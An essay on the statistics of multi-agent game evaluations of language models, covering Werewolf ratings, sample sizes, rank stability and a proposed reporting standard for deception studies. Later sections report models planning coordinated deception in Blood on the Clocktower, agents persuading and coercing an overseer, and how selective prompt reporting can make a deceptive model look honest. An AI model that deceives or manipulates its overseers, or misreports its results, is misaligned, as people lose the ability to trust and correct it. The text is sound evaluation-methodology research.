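With eight models and repeats allowed, there are 36 ways to choose the two werewolves, 8 ways to choose the seer, 8 to choose the doctor, and 330 to choose the four villagers. Multiplying these gives 760,320 line-ups, before counting different speaking orders. Game Arena's tournament could have covered at most 4% of them. Playing each line-up 1,000 times would take about 760 million games.

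Requiring every model to fill exactly one seat would cut the number of line-ups to 840, with about 37 games for each. But the tournament would not measure how a model plays alongside its own copies, and the margin of error for a single line-up would still be 16 points.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore combine results from different line-ups. In one analysis, they take every group of models that filled a role and estimate how its win rate changes when one model replaces another. Some groups still have little data, since the 330 possible groups of villagers average about 95 games each. Averaged over all groups, Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised a team's win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. The effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on the model it replaced.

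### How Game Arena calculates its Werewolf ratings

The main rating simplifies the data further. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduce it to 32 win rates, one for each model in each of the four roles, regardless of which models filled the other seats. Each model has played the seer about 3,900 times and a villager about 15,700 times, so the margins of error for those win rates are about 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points.

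These 32 win rates are used to calculate the payoffs in a game with three meta-players. One chooses a role, and the other two each choose a model. The first model-player receives its model's win rate in that role minus the other model's, and the second receives the negative of that number. The role-player receives the absolute difference between the two win rates. Suppose one model wins 60% of its games as the seer and another wins 50%, while as villagers they win 54% and 53%. The role-player then receives 10 points for choosing the seer but only 1 for choosing the villager.

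The design comes from *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), where the third meta-player chooses a prompt instead of a role. The design rewards choices that distinguish between strong models.

The next step is to find a correlated equilibrium. A hypothetical mediator draws a role and two models from a joint distribution and tells each meta-player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no meta-player can expect to gain by ignoring its instruction. Many distributions can satisfy this condition, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy. They avoid a Nash equilibrium because it might put all its weight on the most revealing role, which would make the ratings too sensitive to noise in that role's results.

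Before solving for the equilibrium, they soften the payoffs. They treat each win rate as a normal distribution and calculate the probability that a draw for one model exceeds a draw for the other. More uncertainty brings this probability closer to one half, which is supposed to reduce the weight on noisy roles. But they give the spread as √(v(1 − v)), where v is the win rate. This is the standard deviation of a single game's result, and it does not shrink with more games. Under this formula, a draw for a model that wins 55% of its games exceeds a draw for one that wins 50% with a probability of 53%, whether they have played ten games or ten thousand. Using the standard error for 3,900 games instead would raise the probability above 99.9%. If the program follows the published formula, the softening hardly distinguishes a role with few games from a role with many.

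A model's final rating is its average result against the rivals and roles drawn from the equilibrium. For the bootstrap intervals, the researchers recalculate the win rates and spreads in each resample and solve for a new equilibrium. The table shows the results beside the Copeland scores from the same games.

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Copeland score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
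| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01% to 0.21%) | 7 (7 to 7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67% to −0.05%) | 6 (5 to 6) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72% to −0.52%) | 5 (4 to 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98% to −0.64%) | 4 (4 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33% to −3.01%) | 3 (3 to 3) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05% to −4.41%) | 2 (1 to 2) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17% to −4.39%) | 1 (1 to 2) |
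| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93% to −5.63%) | 0 (0 to 0) |

### What the equilibrium gains and costs

This method has an advantage because it can give more weight to roles that distinguish between models. Suppose one model's win rate is 10 points higher than another's as the seer and equal in every other role. Because a model is the seer in only one game in eight, its overall win rate is just 1.25 points higher. With Game Arena's number of games, that is about 3 standard errors, while the difference in the seer's games alone is about 9. The role-by-role results also point to specific weaknesses. For example, playing the seer lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest this may be because these models struggle to share what they know without attracting suspicion.

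A table of the 32 win rates would show the same weaknesses and be easier to read. Readers cannot tell how often Grok 4 wins from its equilibrium rating of −5.28%. The leader's rating is also always about zero, because in an exact equilibrium no model can do better on average than the equilibrium itself. If a stronger model joined the pool, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating would fall below zero even if it played no worse.

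This probably also explains why the leader's interval is so narrow, at plus or minus 0.11 points compared with 1.15 for GPT-5 mini. If the equilibrium includes a model in nearly every resample, that model's rating will be close to zero in nearly all of them. The narrow interval doesn't mean that the leader's skill is known ten times as precisely as GPT-5 mini's.

In small tournaments, the role-player would often choose roles where the gaps between models are mostly noise. A model that plays 100 games is the seer in about 12 of them, so the difference between two models' win rates as the seer has a standard error of about 20 points, compared with 10 points for villagers. Even among equally good models, the largest observed gaps will usually be in the rarest roles, which reward the role-player most. The bootstrap can't correct this, because the role-player favours the largest gaps in each resample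 too.

Game Arena's ratings also lack the protection against copies that motivated Nash averaging. The 32 win rates are averages over the pool, so adding a copy of a model changes them before the equilibrium is calculated. In the three-model cycle with a second C, a table of averages would contain only 43% for A, 57% for B and 50% for C, and the equilibrium would put B first. The method also can't represent a cycle within a role, because it compares models by a single win rate each.

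The choice of equilibrium can add to the problem. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that extensions of Nash averaging to games with more than two players can still let copies affect the ratings. Liu and colleagues explain that ordinary maximum entropy causes this by spreading weight as evenly as possible across all options, including copies. With one copy of option A and three of option B, B gets 75% of the total weight instead of 50%. They replace ordinary entropy with a version that accounts for options with the same payoffs.

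They tested both versions on 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added duplicate prompts chosen to hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply by 250 duplicates. With the new entropy, it stayed in first place even after 500, but the equilibrium rankings based on ordinary entropy changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and might favour its own answers, but that would not explain why the same duplicates affected the two versions differently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their choice only as maximum entropy.

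Ignoring copies isn't always desirable. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that a method unaffected by duplicated tasks gives researchers no way to make an important task count more, and may judge agents on only a few tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the user. A safety researcher who cares mainly about deception could give the werewolf role a fixed weight of 100%, whereas the equilibrium might give more weight to the seer.

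The choice of method made little difference in this tournament. The full results contain no cycle, and Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs give the same order as the Elo and equilibrium ratings. The pool also has two models from each of four companies, so no company is overrepresented.

### Playing others and playing itself

To measure how much ratings depend on opponents, He et al. refitted each model's rating separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models, keeping the opponents' ratings fixed. The ratings changed by 8 Elo points on average, or about 1 percentage point of expected score in an even match.

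GPT-5-mini's werewolves seem to contradict this result. They won 89% of 27 cross-play games (games against other models) but only 37% of 60 self-play games, a difference of about 456 Elo points. Chance can't explain a gap that large over this many games.

The main reason is that GPT-5-mini also plays the village very well. This can be checked by adding up the two sides' strengths in log-odds. Werewolves won 56% of the tournament's games, which is 0.24 in log-odds. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89%, or 2.09, so they were 1.85 better than average. The werewolves that faced GPT-5-mini's villages won only 4%, or −3.18, which is 3.42 below average. Putting these together gives

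0.24 + 1.85 − 3.42 = −1.33

This corresponds to a predicted win rate of 21% for the werewolves in self-play. They won 37% (interval 26% to 49%), so the villagers' strength accounts for the whole drop, which was smaller than predicted. There is no sign that werewolves are at a special disadvantage against copies of themselves. The prediction is rough because the village's 96% win rate is based on only 27 games. If the village's true rate were 82%, the lower end of the Wilson interval, the same calculation would give the werewolves 58%.

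The Resistance gives similar results. The tournament ratings predict that GPT-5-mini's spies would win 22% of games against its own loyal players, and they won 33%. The predicted rate for Qwen2.5-3B's spies is 93%, and they won all 60 games. Separate ratings for the two sides predict self-play fairly well in both cases, even though the ratings exclude self-play results.

The 8-point average and the drop from 89% to 37% are compatible, because only the ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents. A model could still be unusually weak in Werewolf without the average showing it, because the average pools all the competitive games. A model plays only 18 Werewolf games against the top three opponents, so the margin of error there is about 23 points.

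Anyone who reports a raw win rate still has to say who the opponents were. GPT-5-mini's win rate as a werewolf would fall from 89% to about 84% if a copy of it joined its nine opponents in the tournament, and to about 37% if all the villagers it faced were as good as GPT-5-mini. A model's win rate as a werewolf can therefore fall from one year to the next because detectors have improved, even if it deceives as well as before.

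A fixed opponent would make results from different years easier to compare. He and colleagues added a scripted player that chooses its moves at random, and set its rating to 1,000. In the hidden-role games, GPT-5-mini was rated 312 points above it and Qwen3-1.7B 30 points above it. The random player is a useful baseline for general competence, but villagers that vote at random can't be deceived, because nothing a werewolf says affects their votes. A fixed reference for deception has to be a player whose choices depend on what other players say, such as an older model whose weights remain available.

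## What happens to rankings when games are removed or the game is changed

Researchers can test a ranking by removing some of the recorded games and ranking the models again, which shows how much of the order could be due to chance. They can also have the same models play a different game to see how much of the order carries over.

### Smaller samples from large tournaments

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew bootstrap samples from their 31,472 games of Werewolf and counted the cycles in each. Full-size samples contained 0.047 cycles on average, so at least 95% of them had none. With only 1,000 games per sample, the average rose to 2.048. The complete results contain no cycle, so the cycles in the small samples are almost certainly spurious.

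With all the games, the Elo ratings have a margin of error of about 8 points. With 1,000 games, the margin would be about 45 points, and the top five models lie within 55 points of one another. Weaker models will therefore often come out ahead of stronger ones, and some of these reversals will complete a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Two cycles in a tournament of 1,000 games would not be good evidence of real ones, because this pool produces that many by chance. If eight models were equal, each group of three would have a one in four chance of forming a cycle. The 56 groups would contain 14 cycles on average, and more games would not reduce that number.

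Even the full tournament settles only three of the eight places. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the models by Ranked Pairs in each full-size sample, and the 95% intervals contained a single place only for the models in first, fifth and eighth. GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from second to fourth, and its Elo interval overlaps with Gemini 3 Flash Preview's. Detecting the gap between those two models with 80% power would take about 1.9 million games, if the true gap is the measured 2 points and the two errors are independent.

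Other studies seem to need far fewer games. SocialGym, by He and colleagues, ranked the models on a random 800 games, about a fifth of the competitive ones, and this ranking correlated at 0.94 with the full ranking. The rankings from the earlier and later halves of the games correlated at 0.88, with GPT-5-mini first and GPT-4o second in both.

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Cournot duopoly needs 20 runs and Colonel Blotto needs 200 to reach 95% decision accuracy, meaning that 95% of model pairs are in the same order as they are after all 300 runs.

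*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended Game Arena to 39 models and ten games, none of which has hidden roles. The team built the adaptive scheduler that the first Game Arena study had proposed, which schedules fewer games between two models once their order is clear. They tested it by replaying a complete chess tournament of 18 models and 6,120 games. The scheduler used 1,462 games and put about 1.7 of the 153 pairs in a different order from the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs put about 3.2 pairs in a different order. The scheduler found the full tournament's top five models in every run, while the even schedule did so in only 54.5% of runs.

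### Why the answers differ

The difference between 20 runs and 200 comes from how far apart the models' scores are. On a scale of 0 to 100, the ten models' average scores range from 7.8 to 48.9 in Cournot duopoly, while nine of the ten lie between 49.6 and 50.6 in Colonel Blotto. Scores in Colonel Blotto also vary less from run to run, but not by enough to make up for the small gaps between models.

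Changing a game's rules can narrow the spread of ratings for the same models. When He and colleagues removed the discussion from Werewolf, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.91 with the original, but the ratings spanned 232 Elo points instead of 725. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the rating gap, so separating the same models without discussion would take about ten times as many games.

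A subsample also agrees with the full tournament partly because it is a part of it. Let V be the variance of the models' true strengths, s² the error variance with all the games, and f the fraction of games in the subsample. The expected correlation between the subsample's ratings and the full ratings is

√((V + s²)/(V + s²/f))

If the models were all equally good, V would be zero and the correlation would be √f. A random fifth of the games would have a correlation of 0.45 with the full results, even though both contained only noise. He and colleagues estimate that SocialGym's overall ranking has a reliability of 0.97, meaning that real differences account for 97% of the variance, V/(V + s²). With that value, the formula gives a correlation of 0.95 for 800 games, close to the reported 0.94. But the correlation between two separate tournaments of 800 games would be only about 0.87.

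Decision accuracy has the same problem. Even if two models were identical, 200 runs drawn without repeats from the 300 would rank them in the same order as the full set 80% of the time. The 95% for Colonel Blotto therefore overstates how often 200 runs would identify the truly better model.

The earlier and later halves of SocialGym share no games, which makes 0.88 the more demanding result. It is still a single split of ten models, and its value is sensitive to small changes. Spearman's rank correlation, which He and colleagues use, is

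1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(N(N² − 1))

where d is the number of places a model moves and N is the number of models. With ten models, a value of 0.88 can mean that one model moved four places and the four it passed each moved one. Random halves would agree at about 0.94, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

Rank correlation falls only slightly when neighbours swap places. By the same formula, one such swap among ten models lowers it by 0.012. If first and second place swap, third and fourth swap, and so on down the list, every model is in the wrong place but the correlation is still 0.94.

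This largely resolves the apparent conflict between SocialGym and Game Arena. Based on the published ratings and margins, 1,000 games of Werewolf on Game Arena should produce ratings that correlate at about 0.92 with the full results. The ranking would look stable by He and colleagues' measure, even though a sample of that size contains two spurious cycles on average.

### Wide fields and close neighbours

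A high rank correlation is good evidence that a tournament has put a wide field in roughly the right order, but poor evidence that the model in second place is better than the one in third. After 147,015 games, the combined ranking from Plomecka and colleagues separates 693 of the 741 pairs of models (94%), but only 6 of the 38 pairs of neighbours have 95% intervals that don't overlap. (Requiring separate intervals is stricter than testing the difference directly, so a few more neighbours may be distinguishable.) The intervals for second and third place overlap, with Gemini 4 Argon at 361 (354 to 368) and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356 (349 to 364).

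In a simulation the true order is known, so a ranking from a sample of games doesn't have to be judged against a tournament that is itself uncertain. Plomecka and colleagues simulated ten models whose skills had a standard deviation of 220 Elo points. The ranking from a complete tournament with 40 games per pair had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the true order, but still had about 1.3 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. The scheduler reached a correlation of 0.974 with 62% fewer games.

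Those savings depend on a wide spread of Elo ratings among the models. In the real tournaments, pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. In the Werewolf tournament, 10 of the 28 pairs are within 40 points and no pair is more than 151 points apart, so the scheduler would save much less.

| Result | Spread of the models | Does the sample overlap with what it is compared with? | Question it answers |
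|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGym, 800 games, correlation 0.94 | 200 Elo points over all games | Yes, about a fifth | Is a wide field in roughly the right order? |
| SocialGym, two halves, correlation 0.88 | 200 Elo points over all games | No | Is a wide field in roughly the right order? |
| Cournot duopoly, 20 runs | 41 points out of 100 | Yes, 20 of 300 runs | Are most pairs in the right order? |
| Colonel Blotto, 200 runs | 2 points out of 100 | Yes, 200 of 300 runs | Are most pairs in the right order? |
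| Game Arena Werewolf, 31,472 games | 2 Elo points between second and third | Not applicable | Which of two close models is better? |

SocialGym can't separate every pair of adjacently ranked models either. With all 18 competitive games, 38 of the 45 pairs of models have intervals that don't overlap, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B are tied at 1,019. The true number of separated pairs is probably lower, because these intervals also treat comparisons from the same game as independent.

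### Playing a different game

Small changes to a game may leave a ranking almost intact. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues repeated their chess tournament with each game starting from one of 20 common openings. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3 Pro Preview swapped first and second place, and the other nine models kept their order.

Changing the game can reorder the models much more. The table ranks the eight models that played all of the first three Game Arena games.

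| Model | Werewolf | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 0.62 between Werewolf and chess, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. Eight models are too few to estimate how well results would transfer between games for other models, but chance in the poker hands does not explain why these eight rank differently. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands (interval 40 to 54) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15 (11 to 19). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute much of that loss to cautious play, since the model folded its big blind to an opening raise 43.8% of the time, more often than any other.

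Even two board games played on the same 64 squares can produce different rankings. In the ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, chess and checkers have a rank correlation of 0.66 across 39 models. Claude Opus 5 is 26th in chess and 6th in checkers. Noise explains very little of the difference between the rankings, since both sets of ratings span more than 1,300 Elo points and most margins of error are below 60.

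He and colleagues checked more formally whether noise could explain why the five families of games in SocialGym rank models differently. They estimated each family's reliability by splitting its games randomly in half, correlating the rankings from the two halves, and adjusting for the smaller number of games in each half. If a family's ranking were just the overall ranking plus noise, its correlation with the overall ranking would be close to the square root of its reliability.

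| Family | Correlation with overall ranking | Reliability | Ceiling (square root of reliability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Social strategy | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Normal-form (simple matrix games) | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Bluffing | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Economic | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The correlations for the last three families fall far below their ceilings, so these families really do rank the ten models differently. The social strategy games exceed their ceiling, which shows that the ceilings are only approximate. This happens partly because each family is included in the overall ranking, which raises its correlation with that ranking. The hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive games, which also helps explain their correlation of 0.96.

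The bluffing games matter most for a claim about deception. They include Liar's Dice and Coup, in which players lie about hidden dice or cards but aren't on secret teams. Gemma3-4B ranks third in these games, and the much larger Gemma3-27B ranks last. He and colleagues also publish a combined deception rating, which puts 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall ranking. But six of the ten games it combines are the hidden-role games, so this agreement doesn't show that skill at Werewolf carries over to bluffing.

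Results can differ within the hidden-role family as well. Qwen3-1.7B is last overall but first in Insider.

### The choice of game as a source of error

A claim that one model detects deceivers better than another is usually meant to apply beyond Werewolf. The choice of game is therefore another source of error, and playing more games of Werewolf does not reduce that error.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* treats the choice of opponents in this way. If two models each play K runs against each of M shared opponents, the smallest difference the study can detect with 80% power is

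2.80 × √((ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K)/M)

Here σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the variances between runs against the same opponent, and ω² is the variance of A's lead from one opponent to another. More runs shrink the σ² terms but do not change ω². In the games that separated any models, the share of detectable differences levelled off after about 150 runs.

The same reasoning applies to kinds of game. Suppose that A and B each play n games of each of G kinds, with win rates near one half, and let ω now be the standard deviation of A's true lead from one kind of game to another. The standard error of A's average lead is

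√((ω² + 0.5/n)/G)

As n grows, this approaches ω/√G instead of zero.

The table gives an example from He et al.'s data. It shows how often GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o voted for a hidden opponent when they played on the majority side. For The Resistance, it instead shows how often they proposed a team without a spy.

| Game | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 77% | 76% | 1 point |
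| Undercover | 99% | 88% | 11 points |
| Spyfall | 60% | 64% | −4 points |
| Chameleon | 82% | 57% | 25 points |
| Insider | 27% | 48% | −21 points |
| The Resistance | 57% | 54% | 3 points |

GPT-5-mini leads GPT-4o by 2.5 points on average. The six leads have a standard deviation of 15.3 points, so the standard error of the average is 15.3/√6, or 6.3 points. With only six values, the 95% margin is 2.57 standard errors, or about 16 points, so these data can't show which model is the better detector across hidden-role games. GPT-5-mini would have led by 25 points in a study that used only Chameleon and trailed by 21 in one that used only Insider.

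Part of the variation between these leads is sampling error, because each percentage comes from only 27 games. If all the votes in a game were identical, sampling error alone would give the leads a standard deviation of about 12 points. Subtracting this variance from the observed variance and taking the square root gives ω = √(15.3² − 12²), or about 10 points. If the votes were less alike, sampling error would be smaller and the estimate of ω larger. An estimate from six kinds of game is crude, but it is good enough to compare designs for a future study of win rates.

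| Kinds of game | Games of each kind per model | Total games per model | Standard error of the average lead, if ω is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 10.4 points |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 10.0 points |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 5.0 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 4.2 points |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 4.1 points |

Six hundred games spread over 12 kinds are about as informative as 6,000 spread over six. Adding a kind of game takes extra work, since researchers have to write the rules and prompts and check that the sides are balanced.

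The formula treats the chosen games as a random sample of the games that matter, which they never quite are. Including near-copies of one game would make the leads look more consistent than they are. Plomecka and colleagues give ten games equal weight in their combined ranking, and five of those are board games with no hidden information. Their bootstrap resamples the matches within each game but keeps the ten games fixed. Its margins of about 7 Elo points therefore cover only the uncertainty in the ranking for these ten games, and would be wider for strategic skill in general.

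Researchers with a fixed budget can also choose which tasks to sample as results come in. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot and Kaisers, 2026) compared methods for doing this on simulated data and on agents that play Atari video games. When the rankings on individual tasks differed greatly from the true overall ranking, choosing tasks by proportional representation reduced the ranking error faster.

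If the question is only which model plays Werewolf better, ω drops out of the formula. With 6,000 games per model, the standard error is then 0.9 points instead of 10.

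## A reporting standard for multi-agent safety evaluations

The number of games a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. One well-documented game can show that a model can deceive. A claim about how often the model deceives needs a rate with an uncertainty interval, and a ranking needs enough games to distinguish neighbouring models.

Patel describes a game of Blood on the Clocktower that is enough to support a claim about ability. Copies of GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. A teammate then whispered to the Demon that it was expendable and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player with the power to learn the teammate's role confirmed that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player,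 and the evil team won.

The whisper and the accusation together show that GPT-6 Astra can plan a deception with a teammate and carry it out. Without the whisper, the accusation might have been a confused attack on a partner, like Qwen3-1.7B's votes in Werewolf. This single game doesn't show how often the model deceives this way, since Patel picked the example from 386 games for being striking.

The players in these games also have permission to lie, so the results are evidence of a model's capability to deceive but provide little evidence of its propensity, which is how likely it is to deceive when nobody has asked it to. The results may even underestimate capability, because several teams in *MINDGAMES* reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as the mafia. The organisers attribute this reluctance to training that favours truthfulness.

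A study can support a general claim without supporting a ranking. When Smith and colleagues had agents try to persuade an overseer, approval rose significantly in 29 of 50 model-environment combinations and fell significantly in one. They conclude that persuasion works but don't rank the models, because each model's results varied too much between environments.

### No deception in ten runs

Finding no deception in a few runs is weak evidence that a model doesn't deceive. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deception in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

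upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without deception | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After ten runs without deception, the true deception rate could still be as high as 26%. A model that deceives in 10% of runs would pass a ten-run test 35% of the time. For larger samples, the upper limit is about 3/n for n runs, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

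These limits assume that the evaluators recognise every deception. If they catch only 80% of deceptions, the limit after ten runs rises to 32%. The limits also apply only to the scenario tested, so a hundred clean runs of one scenario don't rule out frequent deception in another.

### Existing guidance

*MINDGAMES* gives the most specific advice for hidden-role games. It recommends publishing results by role beside the overall score, separating games with errors from those without, and reporting how often an agent and its opponents forfeited. It also advises readers to treat the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that end early typically last less than half the expected length. These thresholds fit the competition, but its four different games are a weak basis for applying them generally.

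The organisers have also released a test that follows their advice. A new agent plays 96 games of Mafia against four agents that no longer change. It plays equally often in each of the six seats, and the results include Wilson intervals and win rates by role. The overall win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the agent is in the mafia in only about 32 games, so its mafia win rate has a margin of about 17 points. The organisers chose 96 games partly because TrueSkill ratings had settled by then, but a settled rating can still be too imprecise to separate two similar agents.

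Official guidance deals mainly with benchmarks that one model takes alone. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidelines for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), says that the draft recognises two sources of random variation: the model's sampling of its answers and the choice of test items. The Princeton researchers support the draft's advice to qualify claims and share transcripts, but they want repeated runs to be required instead of optional. They ran each task five times in their own study.

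In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published more detailed advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to choose the number of test items by power analysis, run several trials per item, report uncertainty, keep full logs, and record the model version, provider and settings. This advice is useful for games too, but the document excludes tests of agents, tests of propensity and the interpretation of results, which together make up most of a multi-agent study of deception.

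Under the author checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), researchers should state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated them and what they assumed. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a win rate of 109%. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a regression model to divide the variation in 22 models' benchmark scores among its sources, such as the difficulty of the questions. A similar model for games could include terms for the opponent, the deal and the kind of game.

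There seems to be no good count of how often researchers follow such advice. Bjarnason and colleagues write that studies of coding agents too often rely on a single run or fail to state the number of runs, but they give no figures. Four of the eight hidden-role tournaments compared earlier publish intervals beside their main ranking.

Guidance designed for test items doesn't clearly cover the effect of other players. Unlike the difficulty of a benchmark question, the difficulty of a Werewolf game depends on which other models are playing. Several players also share each result, and another model's formatting error can decide it. An evaluator could follow the general guidance carefully and still publish a misleading ranking.

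### A proposed standard

The following standard is a proposal for studies in which several models play or work together. No organisation has adopted it.

| Item | What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The number of games per model, by role, seat and opponent | A large total can hide a small sample behind each score |
| Line-ups | Which models can share a side, and every model in the pool | Teammates and opponents affect the score |
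| Baselines | Each side's win rate under random play or self-play, and the model used | One side may have an advantage |
| Intervals | Intervals from resampling whole games, or larger units if games share a deal | Players in one game share its result |
| Sensitivity | The minimum detectable difference, corrected for the number of comparisons | A small study will miss many real differences |
| Stopping rule | The planned number of games and any earlier checks of the results | Stopping at a favourable moment produces false positives |
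| Ranking | An interval for each rank, or tiers of models that the data can't separate | Readers take neighbouring ranks for real differences |
| Failures | Failed moves by model and role, the default moves, and any excluded games | Defaults and exclusions can favour a side or a model |
| Versions | Model versions, providers, dates, settings and full prompts | Providers update models, and prompts change scores |
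| Variants | Every model variant, prompt and set of rules tried | The best of several noisy scores is usually too high |
| Interests | Who ran and paid for the study, and whose models took part | Organisers choose the rules, the prompts and the pool |
| Logs | Every message, vote and program decision, and private reasoning where available | Other researchers can check the labels and recalculate the results |

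Results from *MINDGAMES* show why evaluations should list each agent's opponents alongside its win rate. In the Mafia division with no limit on model size, the third-placed agent won 66.0% of its 50 games, while the eighth-placed agent won 77.4% of its 53. TrueSkill accounts for opponents' strength, so an agent can rank higher with a lower win rate. With so few games, chance could also explain the difference in win rates. In the competition's opening stage, some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline players that were always online.

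Choosing the resampling unit takes judgement. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how groups of agents come to agree, combines three models, four topics and three random seeds into 36 cells. It resamples whole cells with all their runs. It also warns that its intervals are probably still too narrow because the seeds aren't independent, so readers can allow for that. If the three seeds for each model and topic always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent cells, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide.

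Calculating sensitivity in advance can prevent a study from having too few runs to reach significance. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares three ways of governing a group of agents, with five runs of each. On several measures, every run under one method scored higher than every run under another. This gives a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest its test can produce with five runs per method. But the study made 15 comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.12, so no result could have been significant. With six runs per method, the same complete separation would have had a corrected p-value of 0.03.

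Exclusions can change a result as much as the choice of model. Smith and colleagues report that coercion raised approval by 15.0 percentage points when they counted only runs in which the agent attempted it and followed its other instructions. Across all runs with the coercion prompt, the increase was 5.7 points, which is the effect of telling an agent to use coercion, whether or not it does. They publish both figures and warn that agents in the coercion runs had more chances to win approval than agents in the comparison runs, which stopped at the overseer's first decision.

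Full logs can also keep researchers from giving the wrong explanation for a real effect. The village won more often when Gao and colleagues gave Werewolf players running role estimates, but the logs showed low consistency between the estimates and the players' actions, at about 0.21. Without the logs, the higher win rate would have suggested that the players had used the estimates well.

Google DeepMind helps run Game Arena, and the organisers balanced its Werewolf rules using a Gemini model before Gemini models took the top two places. Disclosing such interests doesn't mean that a ranking is wrong, but playing more games can't show whether rules balanced using another company's model would have produced the same order.

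### Selective reporting

A developer who tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score tends to overstate the model's ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies do this, and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. With margins of error of about 21 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so this 17-point gap is unsurprising. A company could have kept only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

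Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Several of them work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models and had an interest in the outcome. They disclose this, and the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the leaderboard.

The same problem would arise in a Werewolf tournament. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model with a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 100 games. The top-scoring copy will win about 58% of its games on average, a false lead of more than 50 Elo points. Its confidence interval won't correct for this, because it is calculated as if that copy were the only one tested.

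In a safety evaluation, a developer may prefer a low score. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of runs, and the developer tries ten equivalent prompts with 20 runs each. There is a 73% chance that at least one prompt will produce no deception. If the developer published only that prompt's results, the model would look honest even though the published data were accurate.

*MINDGAMES* reports variants more fully. Seven of the top ten entries in one division of its Colonel Blotto contest came from one team, In2AI, and some differed only in training stage or temperature. The highest-rated of the seven won 96.8% of its games but played only 31, fewer than any of the others. Because the organisers list all seven, readers can see that this was the best of several attempts.

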